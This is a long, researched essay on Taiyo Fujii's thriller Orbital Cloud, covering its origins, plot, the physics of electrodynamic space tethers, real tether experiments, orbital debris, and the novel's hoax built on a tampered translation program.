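# Taiyo Fujii's novel "Orbital Cloud": space tethers, network attacks and the engineers who stop them

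## The author, the origin of the book and its story

*Orbital Cloud* is a science fiction thriller by the Japanese writer Taiyo Fujii. It is about a North Korean plan to disable the world's satellites with thousands of tiny spacecraft, and the web developers, engineers and intelligence officers who try to stop it. Hayakawa Publishing published the Japanese original in 2014, on 21 February according to Goodreads. Viz Media published Timothy Silver's English translation on 21 March 2017 through Haikasoru, its imprint for Japanese science fiction in English.

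The book won two Japanese prizes, the Nihon SF Taisho, which the country's science fiction writers award each year, and the Seiun Award, which its fan groups run. English-language reviewers remarked on how much of the suspense depends on orbital mechanics, the calculation of how objects move around the Earth. In *Orbital Cloud Sets a New Standard for Sci-Fi Spy Adventures*, a reviewer for the bookseller Barnes & Noble reported stopping several times on realising that the tension came from calculus.

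### From software to fiction

Fujii, born in 1971, worked in stage design, desktop publishing, exhibition graphics and software before he wrote fiction. He was still a software developer in 2012 when he self-published *Gene Mapper*, a thriller about genetically modified crops. According to his publisher, VIZ, he released it in instalments, in a digital format he designed himself, and it became the year's best-selling Kindle title on Amazon's Japanese store. SF Encyclopedia's *Fujii Taiyō* repeats the legend that he wrote it on an iPhone. The e-book sold more than 10,000 copies, The Japan Times reported, and Hayakawa then approached him for a full-length novel.

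An expanded version of *Gene Mapper* appeared in print in 2013, and *Orbital Cloud* followed in 2014. The Verge's introduction to the prologue, in *Read an excerpt from Taiyo Fujii's upcoming sci-fi novel, Orbital Cloud*, mistakenly gives the second book's date as 2013. Fujii chaired the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, which presents the Nihon SF Taisho, from 2015 to 2018.

Fujii tends to set his stories only a few years ahead. *Underground Market*, his novel about electronic currencies, is set five years after its publication, and *Orbital Cloud* six. Marissa Lingen, reviewing the translation in *Orbital Cloud, by Taiyo Fujii*, found its 2020 basically the same as her own present, down to brand names such as the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer that appears repeatedly in the book. A drawback of such a near setting is that readers can check it against real events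 almost at once. It also means that the one large invention, the spacecraft at the centre of the plot, appears alongside equipment that readers already know.

Fujii told Nick Mamatas (2017), in *A Positive Future Prevails in Orbital Cloud*, that the novel was inspired by the International Space Apps Challenge, a hackathon that NASA holds every year at sites around the world. He organised a team there called "Our Sphere" to develop a browser-based 3D view of satellite orbits. The work brought him into contact with hundreds of space enthusiasts, and he decided to write a novel about them and about the friend who had invited him.

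That friend was Isana Kashiwai, the developer of GoogleSatTrack, which shows the positions of satellites on Google Maps. In 2011 Kashiwai was watching NASA's television coverage of the Space Shuttle Atlantis returning to Earth when he saw his software in use at Mission Control, as Global Voices (2011) reported in *Japan: Indie service GoogleSatTrack used by NASA*. Fujii remembered the sight with delight and modelled his hero, Kazumi Kimura, on Kashiwai. In the interview Fujii described Kashiwai as someone who "made a small web-app to feel close to outer space".

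Kashiwai's program was thus a partial precedent for a tiny website that matters to the people who run space operations, an idea that might otherwise look like wish-fulfilment. The program displayed satellites conveniently, whereas Kazumi spots something that the professionals have not explained. The premise is easier to accept because, as James Nicoll noted when introducing the novel in *Reviews by Contributor*, a motivated amateur in the book's 2020 can watch what is already in orbit, even though only governments and billionaires can put things there.

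Fujii took the idea for the spacecraft from papers by JAXA, Japan's space agency, on electrodynamic tethers, which are conducting wires in orbit that the Earth's magnetic field pushes or slows when a current flows through them. His fictional version, the space tether, is a pair of small devices joined by a cord. It spins as it orbits and moves without propellant. A swarm of these craft makes up the Cloud of the title.

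### Low Earth orbit and space debris

Most of the action in space takes place in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground, where the International Space Station and most satellites fly. They share it with space debris, which includes dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments. The tracking website N2YO listed 35,755 objects on 10 November 2026, including those in higher orbits.

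Kyoto University (2026) notes that even at altitudes of several hundred kilometres, the extremely thin upper atmosphere can slow a satellite down. Each circuit lowers the orbit slightly, into denser air with more drag, so the object descends faster and faster until it burns up. A working satellite can fire a thruster to climb back, but a spent rocket stage cannot, so its orbit can only shrink.

Kazumi's website, Meteor News, forecasts the shooting stars that debris makes when it falls from orbit. Anyone who knows a piece's orbit and has a fair estimate of its drag can work out roughly when it will fall. If a spent rocket stage climbs instead, the forecast fails, and something must be giving the stage energy. The stage in the novel is anomalous because it gains height. Reviewers usually write that it "accelerates", which can mislead because an object sinking into a lower orbit also travels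 faster.

### The main figures

| Character | Place in the story |
|---|---|
| Kazumi Kimura | Web developer in Tokyo who runs Meteor News and can calculate orbits in his head |
| Akari Numata | Gifted programmer who works alongside Kazumi; Shiraishi's niece and protégé |
| Jamshed Jahanshah | Researcher in Tehran who devises the space tether |
| Ageha Shiraishi | Former JAXA engineer who turns the tether into a weapon for North Korea |
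| Chance Park | North Korean agent and Shiraishi's handler |
| Sekiguchi | Chinese spy who poses as a JAXA official |
| Ozzy Cunningham | Wealthy amateur astronomer in the Seychelles and an investor in Smark's business |
| Daryl Freeman | Staff sergeant at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that tracks objects in orbit |
| Ronnie Smark | Billionaire who finances an orbital hotel and goes up to test it |
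| Judy Smark | Ronnie's daughter, a journalist who blogs from the hotel |

Duncan Lunan (2025), in a review that first appeared in 2017, calls Judy the billionaire's niece, but the niece in the novel is Akari. Summaries from the publisher and the distributor, Simon & Schuster, call Judy his daughter.

### The story

The prologue takes place on 15 August 2015 in a stony field thirty miles west of Tehran. A young man, Jahanshah, unpacks a weather balloon from a rusting van that once belonged to the Japanese postal service. He has reason to hurry, because government drones have been hunting suspected rebels around the city, and a man alone in the desert with a radio transmitter would look like one. Under the balloon he hangs two Tupperware containers with a wire between them. One holds a homemade controller, and the other holds an electron gun that took the last of his money.

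An hour later, at an altitude of twenty miles, the balloon bursts and the containers fall. The gun fires, current runs through the wire, and the Earth's magnetic field pushes the falling apparatus about two hundred metres off its course. Jahanshah records the radio signal on a cassette to decode with a pencil, paper and a calculator. This is his forty-second test. His professor wants practical applications. While the balloon was filling, Jahanshah tried to think of a use for a small satellite that moves freely in orbit, but the alarm on his phone interrupted him before he had an answer.

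According to a review in the online magazine Strange Horizons, the fullest published account of the plot, North Korea obtains Jahanshah's thesis and it becomes the project of Shiraishi, who has left JAXA in disgust at its bureaucracy. By 2020 the craft are in orbit. Lunan says they were smuggled up in launches that look like failures. One Goodreads reviewer gives their number as about 40,000, which would be more than all the objects on N2YO's list six years later.

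The main story takes place over a few days in December 2020. Iran has launched a rocket, SAFIR 3, and its spent second stage is rising when it should be falling, because space tethers gathered around it are pushing it. Kazumi notices the odd data and sees a story that could bring readers to his site. Cunningham, who owns an island and a very good telescope, photographs the stage and announces on his blog that it is a weapon for striking targets from orbit, which he names the Rod from God. The complete review, a book-review site, credits Cunningham with the first sighting. However, the publisher's summary begins with Kazumi and places the weapon rumour afterwards, and the Publishers Weekly review also names Kazumi as the first to spot the trouble.

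Cunningham is wrong about the weapon, and his mistake suits Shiraishi, who spreads the same false story by tampering with translation software. Freeman starts an investigation at NORAD, and the CIA takes an interest too. The stage's new orbit threatens the International Space Station and the Wyvern Orbital Hotel, an inflatable craft that is about to dock with the station. The Smarks are aboard the hotel to promote space tourism, and Judy's posts from orbit alternate with events on the ground as the two gradually learn they are in danger.

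In Tokyo, North Korean agents come after Kazumi and Akari. Two JAXA officials, one of them Sekiguchi under his false identity, hurry the pair from their shared office in Shibuya to the United States. In a Seattle hotel room, they set up a command centre with two CIA officials and NORAD staff. The group works out that small tethered craft are moving the rocket stage, and eventually identifies three separate clouds of them. According to the complete review, Fujii reveals the Cloud only about four-fifths of the way through the book, so the investigators spend most of it reasoning from orbits they cannot explain.

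Meanwhile, JAXA officials confront Jahanshah at the Tehran Institute of Technology. He had no idea that anyone had read his work, let alone built the craft with equipment he could never have obtained. He agrees to help the team in Seattle, but the timing is bad because students are protesting and the Iranian government is shutting off internet access.

The tethers then disable all five of Japan's working surveillance satellites. Shiraishi intends this as the first step in clearing away the satellites and space stations of the established powers, so that countries they have shut out, including Iran and the nations of Africa, can make their own start in space. His employers fear retaliation and want the destruction to look like an accident at first.

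Shiraishi has not accounted for his niece, Akari, who can analyse and anticipate his thinking once she recognises him. Lunan counts this coincidence among the less convincing parts of the plot. Shiraishi and Chance Park are hiding in an abandoned warehouse a few miles from the Seattle hotel. When their pursuers find them, Sekiguchi tells Shiraishi that his plan will bring only chaos. Kazumi, who admires the space tether and thinks it deserves a better use than terrorism, instead asks Shiraishi to come with him and show the world what he can do. The offer comes too late to save either inventor. Strange Horizons describes both men as tragically trapped in circumstances from which no sympathetic admirer can free them.

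The defenders destroy the Cloud, but accounts differ on how. Lunan writes that the US Air Force launches a 1980s anti-satellite missile from an F-15 fighter, and that the missile's electromagnetic pulse happens to knock out the tethers. Charl, a Goodreads reviewer, describes energy beams from the ground that burn through the cords.

An epilogue takes the story to 2022. Fujii frames the novel with *Earthrise*, the photograph of the Earth that the crew of Apollo 8 took from lunar orbit in December 1968, and a live three-dimensional image of the planet assembled from eighty thousand cameras. On Goodreads, Kyra Boisseree was sad about what becomes of Jahanshah and disliked what she called "such a capitalist ending". Marie Labrousse, also on Goodreads, thought the book handled the contest between rich states and private companies in space with some subtlety, but found the end of the epilogue a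 little ambiguous.

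## How the space tethers work and whether the physics holds

The rocket stage that Kazumi notices keeps climbing despite air drag. A leaking fuel tank can push a stage once, but only a continuing force can raise it day after day. Lifting a one-tonne stage by one kilometre at an altitude of 400 kilometres takes only about 1.2 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a small electric heater uses in an hour, but it is difficult to deliver that energy without burning propellant.

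### A wire, a current and a magnetic field

Fujii's solution is the electrodynamic tether. A satellite in low orbit moves through the Earth's magnetic field at about 7.5 kilometres per second, and so does any wire that hangs from it. The motion drives the electrons in the wire towards one end, as in a dynamo, and sets up a voltage. If the wire, the motion and the field are all at right angles to one another, the voltage is

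V = vBL

where v is the speed, B the strength of the field and L the length of the wire.

A current needs a complete circuit, which the wire forms with the ionosphere, the thin, electrically charged gas of the upper atmosphere. One end of the wire collects electrons from the gas, and an electron gun or similar device at the other end fires them out again. A second wire would not work as the return path, because the same motion would set up the same voltage in both wires.

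The field then exerts a force on the current:

F = ILB

where I is the current. Hendrik Lorentz published the underlying equation in 1895, according to *T-Rex*, a NASA account of a Japanese tether experiment. The force acts at right angles to both the wire and the field. For a vertical wire on a satellite heading east over the equator, where the field points north, that means either straight ahead or straight back.

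If the wire is only generating power, the current flows upwards and the force is a drag, so the satellite loses height. To climb, the satellite needs a power supply strong enough to overcome the natural voltage and drive the current downwards, and the force then pushes it forwards. The satellite expels no exhaust because it pushes against the magnetic field, and through the field against the Earth.

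For example, a one-kilometre wire might carry a current of one ampere and move at 7.5 kilometres per second through a field of 0.00003 tesla. The voltage would be 7,500 × 0.00003 × 1,000, or 225 volts. The force would be 1 × 1,000 × 0.00003, or 0.03 newtons, about the weight of three paper clips.

On a craft of 10 kilograms, that force produces an acceleration of 0.003 metres per second squared. Over a day it adds up to about 260 metres per second, enough to raise the orbit by roughly 500 kilometres. The craft ends up moving more slowly, since higher orbits are slower, and the energy goes into height. Producing the force takes at least 225 watts of electricity, day and night. In full sunlight, a little over half a square metre of good solar cells could supply that, but the craft would also need batteries for the part of each orbit it spends in the Earth's shadow.

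Fujii's craft also spins, which complicates the thrust. Strange Horizons quotes the novel's description of two devices that revolve "like a pair of dancers holding hands". After half a turn the upper device is the lower one, and a current that ran downwards now runs upwards, which turns thrust into drag. The craft must therefore reverse its current every half turn. Even then, the wire spends part of each turn lying along the direction of flight, where the force points up or down and adds no thrust. On average about 64 per cent of the thrust remains, and the climb in the example falls to a little over 300 kilometres a day, which is still more than enough for the plot.

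Jahanshah's balloon test in the prologue is less plausible. The principle is sound, but this experiment could not have demonstrated it. In the excerpt printed by The Verge, the wire is about twenty yards long, and the current moves the containers some 200 metres sideways during a fall of twenty miles. When a steady sideways force acts on a falling object, the ratio of the sideways shift to the fall equals the ratio of the force to the object's weight. Here that ratio is about 1/160. If the whole apparatus weighs half a kilogram, the wire would have to carry more than thirty amperes. A small electron gun delivers thousandths of an ampere, which would move the containers a few millimetres. Twenty miles is also far below the ionosphere, and the air there is dense enough to stop the electrons soon after they leave the gun.

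### The released end piece

If the cord of a spinning tether breaks, the two devices fly off in opposite directions. Strange Horizons gives the speed of one such device as 17.7 kilometres per second. Orbital speed accounts for about 7.5 of that, so the spin would have to supply the other 10.2.

The figure is consistent with the story as Charl, the Goodreads reader, describes it, with one half of each pair falling to Earth and the other leaving the Solar System. A speed of about 16.4 kilometres per second, in the direction of the Earth's own motion, is enough to leave the Solar System from low orbit. The half that falls would lose 10.2 kilometres per second and drop out of orbit at once.

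The cord is the problem. In a cord that spins about its middle, the tension is greatest at the centre, and the stress there depends on how fast the ends move, however long the cord is. A cord of even thickness breaks when its ends reach a speed of about

v = √(2T/ρ)

where T is the strength of the material and ρ its density. This limit is the characteristic velocity, the key measure of a tether material in Splitting Infinity's *The economics of space tethers*. For Kevlar it is about 2.2 kilometres per second. For Zylon, one of the strongest fibres on sale, it is about 2.7, and that leaves no margin for the weight of the devices at the ends.

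Fujii's figure is nearly four times too high, so the cord would need a material about fourteen times as strong for its weight. A cord that is thicker towards the middle can exceed the limit, but at 10.2 kilometres per second a Zylon cord would have to weigh millions of times as much as the devices it held. Each device, on a kilometre-long cord, would also have to withstand a force of about 21,000 times its normal weight. Individual carbon nanotubes come close to the necessary strength in the laboratory, but yarns spun from them are far weaker.

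A realistic limit on the spin also changes the ending. With a spin of 2.7 kilometres per second, the forward device leaves at 10.2 kilometres per second when the cord is cut, just short of the 10.6 it needs to escape the Earth. It would stay in a stretched orbit and pass back through the satellites' altitudes on every circuit, so cutting the cords would turn about half the Cloud into fast debris.

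### How the Cloud attacks

In the novel, the Cloud pushes the Iranian stage and disables satellites. A hundred craft like the one in the example would together exert three newtons if they lost no force to spinning. If they were attached to a one-tonne stage, they could raise it and themselves by about 250 kilometres a day. Attaching them would be awkward, because a spinning craft cannot push steadily against a stage. It would have to hook on with one end or tap the stage many times.

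Strange Horizons quotes Shiraishi's vision of the second job, in which the end devices strike the satellites "at low relative velocity" and the satellites stop working or spin out of control. Lunan compares the swarm to a flock of starlings and writes that the tethers converge on their targets and punch holes in them. The two descriptions are compatible, because a craft can match its target's orbit and approach at walking pace while its ends whirl at a hundred metres per second. At that speed a five-kilogram device carries 25,000 joules, several times the energy of a rifle bullet.

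An ordinary anti-satellite weapon hits its target at several kilometres per second and shatters it. China did this to its own weather satellite Fengyun-1C in 2007, and the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) still lists fragments among the objects that pass close to satellites. A gentle strike leaves the satellite mostly in one piece. This makes the attack look more like an accident, as Shiraishi's employers want, and keeps the orbit cleaner for the newcomers he hopes to help.

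The victory he imagines, though, is much too fast, with the whole orbital infrastructure gone in an instant. Satellites circle the Earth in many different planes. To tilt its orbit by 30 degrees, a craft must change its velocity by about 3.9 kilometres per second, which would take two weeks at the rate in the example. North Korea could have positioned the craft beforehand, but that would have spread them out and made a single Cloud around the stage harder to explain.

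GPS satellites, which are on Shiraishi's list, are even harder to reach. They orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, where the magnetic field is about sixty times weaker than in low orbit and the charged gas is much thinner, so a tether there would produce very little thrust.

The investigators go without an explanation for most of the book, which is plausible for devices a few centimetres across but less so for long cords. In 1994 a seven-kilometre remnant of a NASA tether was easy to see with the naked eye when the Sun lit it. Lunan calls the fictional tethers comparatively short, which would make them harder to see. However, a shorter wire gives less thrust for the same current, so they would also change orbit more slowly.

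### How the defenders destroy it

The F-15 missile with an electromagnetic pulse that Lunan describes and the energy beams that Charl describes may be successive attacks on the Cloud. The speed of 17.7 kilometres per second given in Strange Horizons supports Charl's account on one point, since an end piece can leave at that speed only if its cord has broken.

The pulse is less plausible as engineering. The real F-15 missile, which the US Air Force tested in the 1980s, carried no explosive warhead and destroyed its target by colliding with it. Such a collision does not produce a pulse that could disable a swarm. A nuclear explosion in space could produce one, and long wires would pick it up well, but the explosion would also endanger every friendly satellite nearby.

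Charl objects to two other things. One is a formation of AWACS aircraft, the US Air Force's flying radar stations, which fly upside down above the Cloud to get a better image of it. No aircraft can climb above a satellite, so Charl is right if Fujii wrote "above". But Fujii probably meant the aircraft to be underneath, because an AWACS radar scans outwards and down, and a crew would have reason to roll over only if the Cloud were above them. That is still implausible, though less so, because a four-engined jet the size of an airliner could fly inverted for a few seconds at most.

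Charl also objects to the direction of the beam. The defenders tune it so that a cord absorbs energy only when it lies at right angles to the beam, which lets them choose when the cord burns through and therefore where the two ends go. But the beam comes from the ground, and Charl says that the tethers spin parallel to the Earth's surface. They would then always be at right angles to the beam, so the defenders couldn't control the timing.

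This is correct for a transmitter directly below the Cloud. A transmitter that targets the Cloud near the horizon would give the defenders back most of their timing. With the Cloud at an altitude of 400 kilometres, the beam would arrive only about 20 degrees off the horizontal, and a flat-spinning cord would be perpendicular to it just twice in each turn. However, the beam would have to travel about 2,300 kilometres instead of 400, which would weaken it more than thirtyfold.

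Flat spinning also limits where the propulsion works. A horizontal wire produces no forward thrust over the equator, where the magnetic field runs level with the ground. It works only at higher latitudes, where the field dips steeply.

Heat is a more serious difficulty than the angles, though neither reviewer mentions it. At 2,300 kilometres, the beam from a 100-metre dish transmitting one megawatt at a wavelength of ten centimetres would be more than two kilometres wide and deliver about a quarter of a watt per square metre. Sunlight, which the cords already withstand, delivers about 1,360 watts. A wire gathers radio waves from a strip wider than itself, but not nearly wide enough to make up the difference. To burn the cords, the defenders would need a transmitter thousands of times more powerful.

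### Tethers that have flown

The propulsion is on firmer ground than the battle, because space agencies have tried most of its parts.

| Flight | Tether | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 11, 1966 | 30 m | Two linked craft rotated slowly together |
| TSS-1, 1992 | 20 km planned | Stopped at 256 m after a protruding bolt jammed the reel |
| Plasma Motor Generator, 1993 | 500 m | Carried current in both directions during a seven-hour test |
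| TSS-1R, 1996 | 20.7 km planned | Reached 19.7 km, then broke after an electrical discharge |
| KITE, 2017 | 700 m planned | Failed to deploy, though its electron emitter worked |
| TEPCE, 2019 | 1 km | Deployed in November, and the craft re-entered in February 2020 |

TSS-1 and its repeat, TSS-1R, were joint American and Italian experiments on the Space Shuttle. Lunan attributes their troubles to manufacturing faults rather than the concept, and the measurements support this. Before it broke, the second tether generated about 3,500 volts. The simple formula, with the field from the worked example, predicts about 4,400 for a perfectly perpendicular wire, so the measured result is in the right range. The current was up to three times what earlier models had predicted.

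The Plasma Motor Generator is the test most relevant to the novel. Lee and Elder (2012) list it among the milestones of tether research because it ran in both power and thrust modes. NASA hung its wire from the spent second stage of a Delta II rocket. So twenty-one years before *Orbital Cloud*, a used rocket stage in orbit carried a device that could push it upwards, although the test was far too short to lift it noticeably.

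Japanese engineers were considering similar ideas before Taiyo Fujii wrote the novel. In *Space Tether Technology and Experimental Study* (2007), Hironori Fujii, Watanabe and Kusagaya reviewed a small-satellite experiment for raising an orbit without fuel. Hironori Fujii, who shares the novelist's surname, also led the T-Rex project, which unrolled a 300-metre tape from a suborbital rocket in August 2010.

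JAXA's own tether trial, KITE, came after the novel. The agency mounted it on a cargo ship that had delivered supplies to the International Space Station, as a step towards tethers that would drag debris out of orbit. The trial failed weeks before the English translation appeared. In the interview with Mamatas that March, Fujii named JAXA's tether project among the things he most wanted to see get going. He also recalled that someone from JAXA had visited him while he was writing *Orbital Cloud* to ask for the secret of its tether. The visitor smiled when Fujii explained the concept, though Fujii did not say why.

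The US Naval Research Laboratory designed TEPCE, two small devices joined by a conducting tape, to raise or lower its orbit by driving current in either direction. Its layout is the closest of these craft to Fujii's, but it mainly demonstrated a rapid descent. Matsuo's (松尾) *カーボンナノチューブ製テザーによる超低高度軌道維持* ("Keeping a very low orbit with a carbon nanotube tether") describes a proposed mission from JAXA's small-satellite programme to produce thrust. It would run solar power through a tether made partly of nanotubes and look for a change of orbit. The long-term aim is to keep satellites at altitudes where drag would soon bring them down. This would apply Fujii's principle against the same drag that should have brought down his rocket stage, but none of the flights so far has lifted a craft by hundreds of kilometres.

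### What the Cloud would destroy today

When the novel came out in Japan, roughly 1,200 satellites were working in orbit. On 2 November 2026 ESA put the number at about 15,800, up from the roughly 11,000 it reported in 2025. Surveillance networks now track about 47,360 objects of all kinds, so a Cloud of 40,000 craft would nearly double that total. ESA also estimates that 1.5 million pieces of debris measure between one and ten centimetres across, most of them too small to track.

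ESA issued the newest edition of its Space Environment Report on 8 September 2026. According to ESA's overview of the report, operators launched more than 4,000 satellites and other payloads in 2025, and projections for the next hundred years show collisions in low Earth orbit multiplying in a runaway process. In the May edition, ESA wrote that collisions would increase the debris even if all launches stopped.

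An attack on the novel's scale would therefore do more damage now than in Fujii's 2020. People on the ground would lose satellite internet, weather images and much of their warning of storms, though GPS would probably survive because its satellites orbit higher. The worst effect in orbit would be that operators could no longer steer their satellites. Thousands would drift uncontrolled through the most crowded band, between 400 and 600 kilometres, where satellites have to be steered to avoid collisions.

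Many of those would fall within a few years, because the air at that height still slows them. About 1,200 intact objects re-entered in 2025, so losing every working satellite would equal thirteen years of re-entries at that rate. Satellites above about 800 kilometres would stay up for a century or more and keep colliding. Breaking a satellite does not bring it down, though Shiraishi expects the ones he attacks to fall into the atmosphere and clear the way for others.

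The tethers could do that if he used them differently. Two craft like the one in the worked example, acting as brakes, could lower an 800-kilogram satellite from 550 to 250 kilometres in about four weeks, and drag would then bring it down within days. ESA now considers active debris removal necessary to stop the amount of debris from growing, and a fleet of 40,000 such craft would be far larger than anything it has proposed.

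## The information attack and the book's view of engineers

If tens of thousands of craft push a rocket stage around low Earth orbit, someone will eventually wonder why it moves. Shiraishi needs skywatchers to believe a wrong explanation until the Cloud is ready. Cunningham, the amateur astronomer in the Seychelles, unknowingly supplies one.

### The Rod from God

An excerpt on Worlds Without End, a science fiction database, shows Cunningham inventing the weapon. He has just filmed SAFIR 3's second stage crossing the sky and counted five flashes. He blogs as X-Man, a well-known crank, and wants people to look up, so he searches for the most sensational explanation. Nuclear weapons and aliens seem stale to him. He settles on a killer satellite and names it after a bad film's orbital weapon, which drops tungsten warheads.

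Cunningham picks the International Space Station as the target in his story about an Iranian weapon because it is more surprising than the obvious choices, Israel or the United States, and because the average reader won't know how unlikely it is. He offers a thousand dollars on a job site for an illustration, then posts his real images and radar data, which he expects to make the story look reliable even if they serve "only as decoration".

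The trick works because it attaches a false explanation to accurate measurements. Anyone who checks the numbers finds that the stage really is gaining height. A spent stage would be useless as a weapon against the ground, since it is a thin, hollow shell that would mostly burn up on the way down. But the stage's new orbit does threaten the station, the target Cunningham made up, so his story is harder for NORAD to dismiss than an ordinary hoax.

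### The altered speech

Shiraishi's side then makes North Korea's leader appear to confirm the rumour. According to Lunan, the Western news agencies in the novel all use the same commercial program to translate the leader's speeches into English. The plotters alter the program with code hidden in a cat food advertisement. When the leader gives a speech about space, the program translates one of his favourite boasts as a vague reference to the Rod from God. Lunan presumes that the leader knows nothing about this.

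A Goodreads reader called Scintilla mentions a spyware advertisement and a corrupted translation database, and thought the book's spoofing tricks felt "incredibly realistic". An advertisement on a web page can carry code that runs in a visitor's browser. That code could not normally reach a translation company's database, but if it installed spyware on an employee's computer, the attackers could use that employee's access to change the database.

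When Fujii wrote the novel, most commercial translation engines were statistical. They stored phrases with their most likely translations, learned from existing human translations. An attacker could raise the score of one false pairing without affecting other sentences. By 2020 the large services had moved to neural networks, which have no separate phrase entries for an intruder to edit. The plotters would then have had to plant false examples in the training texts or change the finished English before it reached the customer.

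The attack exploits the agencies' reliance on one supplier. An editor who sees the same quotation from several agencies will usually take it as confirmed, but here the agencies have all copied the same error. Because the plotters change only the English version, the rest of the world cannot understand why the West is so alarmed.

Lunan compares the episode to Nikita Khrushchev's 1956 remark "we will bury you", which frightened Americans but, in Lunan's view, meant little more than "we will dance on your grave". The comparison is only partly apt, because Khrushchev's interpreter translated him accurately and listeners misunderstood the words, whereas Shiraishi's version is a forgery. Anyone who checks the original Korean can expose it. South Korean journalists would do so at once, the CIA employs linguists, and North Korea's state news agency publishes its own English versions. The deception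 would probably last hours, which is still useful in a plot that takes only a few days.

The wording is also suspicious, because Cunningham made up the label for an audience of geeks and a North Korean leader would hardly use it for his own weapon. The timing implies that the plotters had access to the translation engine before Cunningham posted anything and only had to fill in the name.

A deeper problem is that the attack undermines the plan it serves. Shiraishi's employers want the loss of the satellites to look like an accident at first, yet the altered speech has their leader boasting of an orbital weapon just before satellites begin to fail. The complete review doubts that North Korea would care about international reaction. If that is right, the contradiction matters less, but the employers also have less reason for secrecy. The decoy is also badly placed, because the tethers are gathered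 around the stage and every telescope that turns towards the Rod from God is also pointing at the Cloud.

Reviewers disagree about how well the deception works. Lunan says it sidetracks NORAD at first, while one Goodreads reviewer says NORAD doesn't take the rumour seriously. According to Strange Horizons, officials at NORAD and the CIA look for ways to shoot the stage down. All three accounts could be right if the analysts doubt the story while their superiors prepare in case it is true.

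Well into the book, a line still reads, "Not a single organization anywhere currently sees the space tethers as a threat". The complete review finds this unbelievable and argues that governments everywhere would be sounding alarms. The hoax makes the calm easier to accept, since officials busy with an imaginary weapon have less attention for a real one, but it is much harder to accept once the investigators have explained the tethers.

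### The defenders' tools

The defenders start from data that anyone can download. In the excerpt, Cunningham complains that Meteor News almost made him miss the stage, and he curses its "TLE data". A TLE, or two-line element set, is a short text record of an object's orbit. The US military publishes one for most of the objects it tracks, and free software uses it to predict where the object will be, though the standard calculation doesn't account for an engine.

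Even a small push soon has a measurable effect. At an altitude of 400 kilometres, each extra kilometre of height adds about 1.2 seconds to an orbit. A satellite there makes about 15.5 orbits a day, so a stage that has risen by one kilometre is about 19 seconds late after a day, or some 145 kilometres behind its forecast position. An amateur with a camera and an accurate clock could notice the delay. The complaint also shows that Cunningham was using Kazumi's forecasts when he filmed the stage.

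This makes part of Kazumi's talent for mental arithmetic believable, because someone who knows a few such rules could estimate a delay in their head. Nobody could track thousands of craft in their head while each one keeps changing its thrust, so that job needs software, which is Akari's speciality.

The cheap computers are believable too. Lingen was glad that a science fiction writer had noticed what people can do with a Raspberry Pi. One of these boards can calculate forecasts for 40,000 known objects in seconds, but it cannot find unlisted ones. The defenders need radar and large telescopes for that, so they need either NORAD or a rich man with an observatory.

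The command centre in the Seattle hotel room brings these resources together. The people who can do the calculations sit beside people who can give orders, with no managers between them. Elsewhere, according to the complete review, Fujii writes at length about organisational hierarchies that get in the way when speed matters. The review found this satire amusing but exaggerated for such a large emergency. Bryan Alexander, on Goodreads, thought the Japanese bureaucracies looked worst.

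Fujii's satire seems less reliable about NORAD than about JAXA. Lingen, who is American, noticed that Fujii applies Japanese assumptions to how Americans behave in groups and what they want from one another. Lingen enjoyed this because American authors do the same to other cultures.

The team's success also comes rather easily. One Goodreads reader called the amateurs "easy superheroes" who had the answer to everything. Marie Labrousse also found them too competent at times, and added that other characters are surprised by how capable they are.

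### Working from Tehran

Jahanshah has far fewer resources. In the prologue, printed by The Verge, he already lives under tight communication controls. His smartphone, a model usually reserved for foreign businessmen, cannot make calls, and he may send data only through government-approved providers. During the balloon test, he counts radio beeps on his fingers to read the altitude.

While he waits for the balloon to fill, he strokes the phone's aluminium case. The manufacturer is said to have cut a hundred million of these cases from solid metal, a slow and awkward way to make anything in bulk. He takes this as a sign of how much respect the company's engineers enjoyed. He thinks someone who works on spacecraft propulsion would surely find investors in a country like that. As the containers fall, he wishes he could go to America.

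The government's internet shutdown in December 2020 therefore completes an isolation that began years earlier. Jahanshah can keep working without a network because he uses a pencil and a calculator, but his results are no use to Seattle unless he can get them out of the country. The shutdown also makes it harder to know who is speaking for Iran. In the publisher's summary, Kazumi receives sensitive information from someone who claims to be an Iranian scientist, and he can hardly check that claim while the country is offline.

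This part of the novel was a good forecast. In November 2019, five years after the book appeared and thirteen months before its main events, the Iranian government cut off almost all internet access for about a week during protests over fuel prices.

### Shiraishi's case and the replies to it

One Goodreads reviewer saw unsupported engineers as a recurring theme, and asked what happens to an engineer who lacks infrastructure and to one who has it but gets no support from the people around him. Jahanshah lacks infrastructure, while Shiraishi had it but was not supported. Strange Horizons describes Shiraishi as a diligent JAXA engineer who was good at finding software bugs, but whose directors took no interest in his ideas or solutions.

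His argument goes beyond his own career. A few rich states reached orbit first and have used it for decades, leaving debris behind. Newcomers must now pay to avoid wreckage they did not create. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 declares that space exploration should benefit all countries, whatever their level of development, but this does little for a country that cannot build a rocket. United Nations sanctions forbid North Korea to launch one. Yet Jahanshah has built a working prototype of a new form of propulsion with money he saved on food. If a craft can be that cheap and needs no propellant, poor countries could skip much of the development the rich ones paid for. Shiraishi sees the established powers' head start as the main obstacle, and he means to remove it by destroying their satellites.

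He calls the plan the "Great Leap For the Rest of the World". In a passage that Strange Horizons quotes, he thinks "So be it" as he pictures satellites with radioactive material on board falling to Earth and causing widespread chaos.

The name recalls Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 in which Chinese villagers tried to catch up with industrial countries by making steel in backyard furnaces. Much of the steel was useless, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Whether or not Fujii intended the echo, it suits the scene in which Sekiguchi, a Chinese spy, answers Shiraishi. Sekiguchi says most of the new space projects will be "poor imitations" of what developed countries already do. The engineers whom Shiraishi wants to save will be "reinventing the wheel with fewer resources and worse technology". Shiraishi snarls that Sekiguchi is wrong and promises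 to feed the engineers fresh and better ideas, starting with the space tether.

Sekiguchi has the stronger argument. Destroying a rich country's satellites does not give a poor one factories, launch sites or trained staff. Shiraishi's answer would also make every new space programme depend on his ideas, giving him much the same power over other engineers that JAXA's directors had over him. His employers also have narrower aims than he does. In Lunan's account, the plan would let North Korea and Iran dominate low and middle orbits and keep their competitors out while they catch up. Control over most African countries' access to those orbits would simply pass to North Korea and Iran.

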